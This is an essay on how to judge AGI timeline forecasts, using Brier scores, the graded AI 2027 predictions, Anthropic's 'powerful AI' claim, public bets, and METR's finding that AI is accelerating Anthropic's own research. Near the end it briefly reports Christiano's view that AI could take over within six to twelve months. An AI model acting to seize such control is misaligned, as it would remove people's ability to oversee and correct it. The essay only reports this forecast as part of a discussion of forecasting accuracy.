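The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If AGI doesn't arrive by the stated date, a forecaster who said 90% scores about five times worse than one who said 40%. Nobody can score a forecast that AGI is "plausible" by that date, because the score would be 0.0025 if the word means 5% and 0.25 if it means 50%.

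The Brier score also penalises exaggeration. Suppose a charity's director privately gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. If she publishes 40%, her expected score is 0.24, which is 60% of 0.16 plus 40% of 0.36. If she publishes 90% because it sounds more urgent, her expected score worsens to 0.49. Publishing what she believes always gives her the best expected score, so donors who used Brier scores to judge forecasts would reward honesty. If AGI did arrive by 2030, donors who remembered only that it had arrived would instead reward whoever had sounded most certain.

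A donor learns very little from one miss by a forecaster who said 20%. Suppose the donor thinks it equally likely that the 20% is accurate and that the true chance was only 5%. A miss would happen 80% of the time if the forecast was accurate and 95% of the time if the true chance was 5%, so one miss should lower the donor's confidence in the forecast only from 50% to 46%. Ten misses in a row on independent 20% forecasts would lower it to 15%. But if a forecaster says 90% and the only alternative is that the true chance was 20%, a single miss lowers that confidence from 50% to 11%.

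AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can run repeated independent tests of a forecast about it. A forecaster can instead predict smaller events that should happen first if the main forecast is right.

### Predictions that come due sooner

AI 2027 makes many checkable predictions, including test scores, company revenues and the size of data centres. Its authors wrote that they wanted to make it possible to "evaluate years later who was right". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They listed their mistakes as well as their successes. For example, they had predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

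Lifland and Kokotajlo still had to decide how to combine the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the predicted speed, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. They chose the lower figures for their headline, which made them look less accurate. One result depended on which version of their forecast they graded. They disclosed that the length of programming task AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the speed their model implied, but only 0.66 times the speed shown on their published graph, which contained an error. An outside grader would still be more convincing, because forecasters who grade themselves can choose the measure after seeing the results.

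In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) compared his expectations with a specific outcome. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August, and he acknowledged that this hadn't happened. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 the same month and said he had a good conversation with Greenblatt about it.

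A forecaster can also admit a mistake before the deadline. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the length of programming task that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66. That was still below her median, but so much of the year remained that, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. Because she had published a range, readers could see how wrong she expected to be. Her error was common, since AI outpaced most forecasts over the 18 months that Todd examined.

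### Reasons for changing a date

A forecaster who moves a date should say what changed. Kokotajlo and colleagues did this in April 2026, when they moved their automated coder forecasts earlier. They cited new measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which showed that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length required of an automated coder from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

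Readers can check the measurements, but not how impressed Kokotajlo was. Going from one-year tasks to three-year tasks takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if each doubling takes four months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so perhaps a third of the change came from a personal judgement. Some judgement is unavoidable, since nobody knows what length of task an automated coder must handle, but anyone who suspects bias should look closely at judgements like this one.

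In 2021 Lifland made his forecasts later because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards short timelines, or had joined the field because they already held them. In mid-2024 he moved his AGI median from 2038 to 2035. He only partly remembers why, but he thinks one cause was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people may have had good arguments, but this kind of influence could also move a whole community towards early dates without anyone lying. Lifland deserves credit for recording it.

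Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal found problems in the model behind AI 2027. Lifland thought titotal was too dismissive of forecasting in general but accepted some of the technical criticisms. In July 2025 he moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the resulting corrections to the model. This is some evidence that the organisation cared about more than sounding urgent, since it could have ignored the criticisms.

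By August 2026 the group had three ways to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, based on task length, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on company revenue. All three gave similar dates. The group found this encouraging but warned that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen one set of results before choosing some of his own inputs. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

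### Dates that keep receding

Critics often distrust forecasters who push their dates back as those dates approach. In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about four and a half years away. By January 2025 it was two and a half years away, but a year later it was nearly five. Someone who compared only the first and last of these forecasts would think AGI had come no closer.

An honest forecaster's predicted date for AGI can keep moving back. If AGI has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, the median arrival date is always about five years away, however long people have waited. The forecast still becomes less believable as time passes, because if it is right, there is only a 25% chance of waiting ten years without AGI and a 6% chance of waiting twenty. A donor can therefore ignore a few years of delay, but after twenty years should doubt the 13% estimate.

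Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo reversed direction and moved his median date for an automated coder about two years earlier. This counts against evasion, because an evasive forecaster wouldn't bring a testable date closer. It doesn't rule out exaggeration, since a group that benefits from urgency might also move its dates earlier. The group's 2025 revisions to later dates are better evidence against exaggeration, because it published them while asking for donations.

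The November 2026 revision was the largest, and it followed a clear forecasting failure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A 4% forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.92, where the worst possible is 1. Lifland and colleagues reported the figure themselves and listed possible explanations, but couldn't decide between them.

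A forecaster can also respond too strongly to new evidence. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he largely agreed with METR's findings at first but came to think that people were reading too much into them. He argues that evidence of AI speeding up AI research doesn't show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon match top experts in every other field, which may require data that is slow to collect. His objection applies more to the group's 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028 than to its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. If AGI hasn't arrived by then and nobody has deliberately slowed development, those probabilities will score between 0.12 and 0.42 (lower is better), compared with 0.04 for the 20% that Kokotajlo gave in early 2026.

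### What Anthropic predicted

Companies' forecasts are often less precise. In recommendations to the White House's science office, published in March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published that November, Greenblatt tried to establish what would prove the company wrong.

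Greenblatt found that Anthropic had predicted powerful AI with different degrees of confidence in different documents. Its blog post said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge" and cited an essay by Amodei, but the essay said only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Anthropic's submission to the government said that such AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed the company meant a probability of about 50%.

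Greenblatt turned Anthropic's description of powerful AI into abilities that people could check. Powerful AI should be able to carry out AI research with virtually no human help, nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Anthropic would have been wrong. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

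| Forecast | Score if powerful AI arrives in time | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if it meant 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, if it meant 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Greenblatt, 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |

Anthropic's penalty for a miss would be four times as large if "expect" meant 50% as it would be if "could" meant 25%. The company could have avoided this ambiguity by stating a probability.

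Greenblatt also wanted a test before July 2027. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but Greenblatt thought this a poor measure because AI can write most of the code without making programmers much faster. He instead compressed the AI 2027 scenario into a schedule for a company on course to build powerful AI by March 2027. AI would have to make the company's research engineers nearly three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, then fully automate their work by December. He expected them to be only 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. If the June milestone were met, he said, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%.

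Anthropic hadn't agreed to this schedule and could say that it had expected something else. But Greenblatt had committed to a forecast of his own, which now looks too slow. He had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and Lifland and colleagues later calculated the same speed-up for Anthropic. By that conversion, the company was closer in November 2026 to the schedule he had drawn up for it than to his own forecast. But AI may be helping in ways other than engineering, and the test of powerful AI is still seven months away.

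Companies also publish goals, which are even harder to score. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI's internal goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and that "we may totally fail at this goal". A company can miss a goal without having made a bad forecast, so a charity that cites this date as evidence for short timelines should call it a goal.

### "Right but early"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described how they defended forecasts that had failed. Some said that a condition of the forecast hadn't been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said that the event had almost happened, that they had been right to err on the side of caution, or that the event would still happen, but later than they had predicted.

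Any of these explanations for a missed forecast can be true. Tetlock was suspicious of them because experts mostly thought of them after getting something wrong. Experts who had been right seldom said that they had been lucky or that events had nearly gone the other way. A donor can apply the same test to AI forecasters. A forecaster who blames bad luck when AI arrives late should also be willing to say that an early arrival was partly good luck.

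People who predict AGI may find it especially tempting to say they were "right but early", because they may never reach a date when they have to drop that defense. It also does little to help anyone who acted on the date. A teacher who gave away her savings because she expected AGI by 2030 has lost the same amount whether it comes in 2045 or never, so the date was the important part of the forecast for her.

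A published range limits how long a forecaster can claim to have been just early. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave the dates by which each of them saw a 90% chance of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's was April 2030, so if it hasn't appeared by then, he will have been badly wrong and not just early. Lifland's was October 2070, so people will have to judge him by his predictions about smaller events, though he may well be right to be so uncertain.

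The whole group will be able to excuse a missed forecast by saying a condition wasn't met, because its forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments agree to a pause in 2027, it would be unfair to call a forecast wrong because no superhuman researcher has appeared. But if a company holds back one model for two months of safety tests, the group could call this a substantial slowdown, while a critic could call it ordinary caution. The group would be more convincing if it said in advance how long a delay would void the forecast.

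### Yudkowsky's early date

Yudkowsky's best-known failed date comes from about 2001, when his institute was trying to build powerful AI itself. The institute expected its AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It gave no probabilities for this range, which had fully passed by the end of 2020. The forecast expressed a builder's optimism about his own project, so it is more like the optimism behind Japan's Fifth Generation programme than a safety charity's warning.

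Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. He changed his mind about the project as well as the date, rather than claiming he had been right but early. Since then he has mostly refused to name a year. That may be a sensible lesson from the failure, but it gives others fewer chances to find out whether his judgement has improved.

Yudkowsky has made a few exceptions. In early 2022 he and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, published their odds that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's Brier score of about 0.71 is better than Christiano's 0.85, though both thought the event unlikely. This is only one result, and it is better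 evidence of how fast each expected AI to improve at mathematics than of when AGI will arrive.

### Putting money on a date

A public bet requires both sides to agree on a date, a definition and odds, which is most of what a vague forecast lacks. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world had ended. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation.

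If Yudkowsky cared only about the money and ignored interest, he would need to put the chance of the world ending by then at 50% or more for this to be a good bet. If he could invest the $100 at 2% above inflation, it would grow to about $129 in 13 years, and the threshold would fall to about 35%. But he joked at the time that he was trying to take advantage of Caplan's habit of winning bets, so the terms may not reflect what he believed.

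A larger bet will be settled at the end of 2027. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten difficult tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Financially, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was at least 91% confident that AI would succeed.

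Bets are a limited test of honesty. A rich person can risk $20,000 to make a point, while a poor one may decline a bet he expects to win. The stakes are also tiny compared with the donations a forecast might bring in. Yudkowsky stands to lose about $100 on his bet with Caplan, while MIRI's individual donors gave $1.8 million in a single fundraiser.

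## Whether the short forecasts were too short

The best-known dates that AI safety groups have recently given for AGI are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But forecasters have made smaller predictions about test scores, revenue and mathematics, and the dates for many of those have passed. If people with short timelines had been exaggerating badly, AI should have fallen well short of their predictions. Since early 2025, it has mostly exceeded forecasters' expectations, including those of some who thought AGI was close.

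### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by AI experts, company leaders, the general public, himself and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the company leaders mostly overestimated it.

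| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
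| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI companies | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Not yet known; he may have been too high |

Todd has a stake in this result, because many readers had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in 2025 that AGI might come by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But he counts himself among the people who underestimated how fast AI would progress. He had not expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

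One reason for his mistake was that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Greenblatt calculated in August 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had historically doubled about every 210 days, but was doubling about every 135 days that year. Between April 2025 and December 2026, the slower rate would multiply the length by about 7 and the faster rate by about 23. A forecast halfway between the two was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, but would still have been far too low.

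Todd also misjudged how test scores grow. If AI improves at a steady percentage rate, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% will later double from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time. Someone who saw the first rise and expects another two points will forecast 12% instead of 20%.

Revenue surprised people for a similar reason. In an earlier article, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The total could accelerate without either main company speeding up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their total grows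 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second.

### What the expert panel predicted

Todd writes that most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and that AI had done so by April. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey behind this claim, gives slightly different figures. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys superforecasters, the public, and experts including AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. Only the public's median forecast was three hours, while the experts' was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. In May, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

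Superforecasters were also slightly ahead of the experts on this measure, although Todd ranks them lower overall. They gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

The experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. AI could handle tasks of about 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, so reaching 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months, close to the historical rate. Reaching eight hours would take only another 1.2 doublings, but the experts' median forecast was that this would take three to four years, or roughly two and a half to three years per doubling. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

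### AI 2027 and the company leaders

Events have moved more slowly than in AI 2027, the forecast easiest to accuse of exaggeration, but the gap is fairly small. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that reality was moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. Todd quotes the same range, but he took it from them, so it isn't independent evidence. The scenario ran for 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At the estimated pace, the same events would take 37 to 47 months and finish between about May 2028 and March 2029.

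The company leaders were early too. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, had settled five by August 2026, and four of them had failed. Three of the failures came from company leaders: Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its failure rate is probably higher than average.

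A forecast that is up to three times too short matters little when it covers six months, but much more when it covers several years. In April 2025, the company heads forecast AGI within five years. If the ratio Todd found also held for that forecast, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040. A charity that repeated the company heads' date to donors could therefore be ten years early, even though they had been only a few months out on smaller predictions.

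### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

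The 2054 median combines the researchers' individual forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that in earlier rounds of the survey, each person gave several years with a probability for each. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. Both steps involve choices that can move the median, but those choices are unlikely to account for an error of 28 years. If the chance of success was the same every year, a 2054 median implies only about a 4% chance by November 2026.

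LEAP's experts score much better, but a forecast with a distant deadline can earn a good score while being 14 years too slow for anyone who had to plan around it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But if the experts' probability was spread evenly over the years, they gave only about a 7% chance of this happening by November 2026.

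Todd did no better, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had thought AI might solve hard problems with known answers long before it had new ideas of its own. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

A stricter question can leave it unclear whether the short forecasts were too short. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so their proof of the Riemann Hypothesis may never count. A forecast of 2035 could still be correct under the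 question's terms, although the proof came nine years earlier.

### Anthropic's speed-up

In November 2026 METR published evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

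The published part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

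METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes it a more credible source than the company itself. It also thought Anthropic might have been too slow to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

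Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. She works for METR but wasn't part of the investigation. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if that matters as much as their labour, tripling the rate of improvement in methods takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for the easiest ideas running out, Cotra estimates that doubling the speed of progress takes roughly ten times as much labour, though she is very unsure. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

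The speed-up surprised people who already had short timelines. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, an outcome that had less than a 4% chance in their most aggressive model. Their figure follows closely from METR's. A pace of 1.9 times normal is a 90% increase, and 80% of that increase is 72%, or about 1.7 times the normal pace. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

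Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of AI 2027, although in August they had judged overall progress to be behind that scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Most gave dates in 2027, while one based on employees' own reports gave mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods use data from the same company and some depend directly on METR's estimate.

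The weakest part of this inference is its estimate of how much of the speed-up AI caused. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, doubling research labour alone speeds up the search for better methods by about 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power makes the search twice as fast. Once he accounts for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Anthropic would still be progressing faster, but it could continue to accelerate only if it kept buying chips.

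### From progress to a date for AGI

LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI in the spring of 2026, and the superforecasters gave 2047. AI was already progressing faster than many forecasts had predicted. Both groups answered before METR's report and might give earlier dates now. The question was also unusual because they had to predict when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so the date could be later if panelists were slow to agree.

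The experts could have predicted too little progress by 2026 and still be right about 2050, because when AGI arrives depends on how much AI still has to improve as well as how fast it is improving. Suppose AGI needs to complete tasks that take a person a month (about 170 hours). Starting from three-hour tasks, task length would have to double nearly six more times. If AGI needs to complete ten-year projects, it would have to double nearly 13 times.

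| Time for each doubling | One-month tasks | Ten-year projects |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.9 years | 4.2 years |
| Seven months | 3.4 years | 7.4 years |

Counted from May 2026, the dates in the table range from early 2028 to late 2033. People who agree about everything AI has done so far could still choose different cells, and someone who doubts that software tasks measure general ability could reject the whole table.

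AI has also beaten forecasts most clearly where a computer can check the answer, as with mathematical proofs, programming tests and most of the tasks behind METR's estimate. Much office work can't be checked this way. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. A critic can fairly say that nothing resembling an economic transformation has happened, although most people with short timelines hadn't predicted one by this date.

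AGI forecasts sometimes move later even when AI is doing better than expected. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier, even though AI had passed Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 in the meantime. This may be partly because Metaculus's definition of AGI includes robotics, which has lagged behind.

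In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. People often combine these two predictions. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running out of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits progress. A shortage could still become serious later, and some methods may work only on larger systems than anyone has yet built.

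Other forecasters have shortened their timelines more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Many people remain sceptical. Christiano's forecast can be checked by the end of 2027, but checking LEAP's could take decades.

### Right dates and bad reasons

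A fundraiser who picks a date because it sounds urgent can still turn out to be right, so a donor who wants to know whether a forecast was honest has to check the reasons behind it as well as the date.

Todd's March 2025 forecast can be judged by its reasons as well as its date, because his article named four things he expected to keep driving progress until 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and tools that let them act as agents. All four were still driving progress in October 2026. If AGI arrives by 2030 because of them, he will deserve more credit than someone who guessed the year, but if it arrives because of an unrelated discovery, his date will have been right partly by luck.

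Forecasters' motives are a poor guide to their accuracy. Taylor argued in 2019 that people who raise money for AI have a reason to predict it early. Yet the company leaders, who had the most to gain, came closer than the superforecasters, who had little at stake. This doesn't show that the leaders were candid, because someone who always promises fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast, as it was in those 18 months.

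In early 2025 the evidence supported a wide range of dates, and the more cautious forecasts have since been less accurate. This makes it harder to argue that short timelines were unreasonable then, but it doesn't excuse a charity that claimed more confidence in one than it had.
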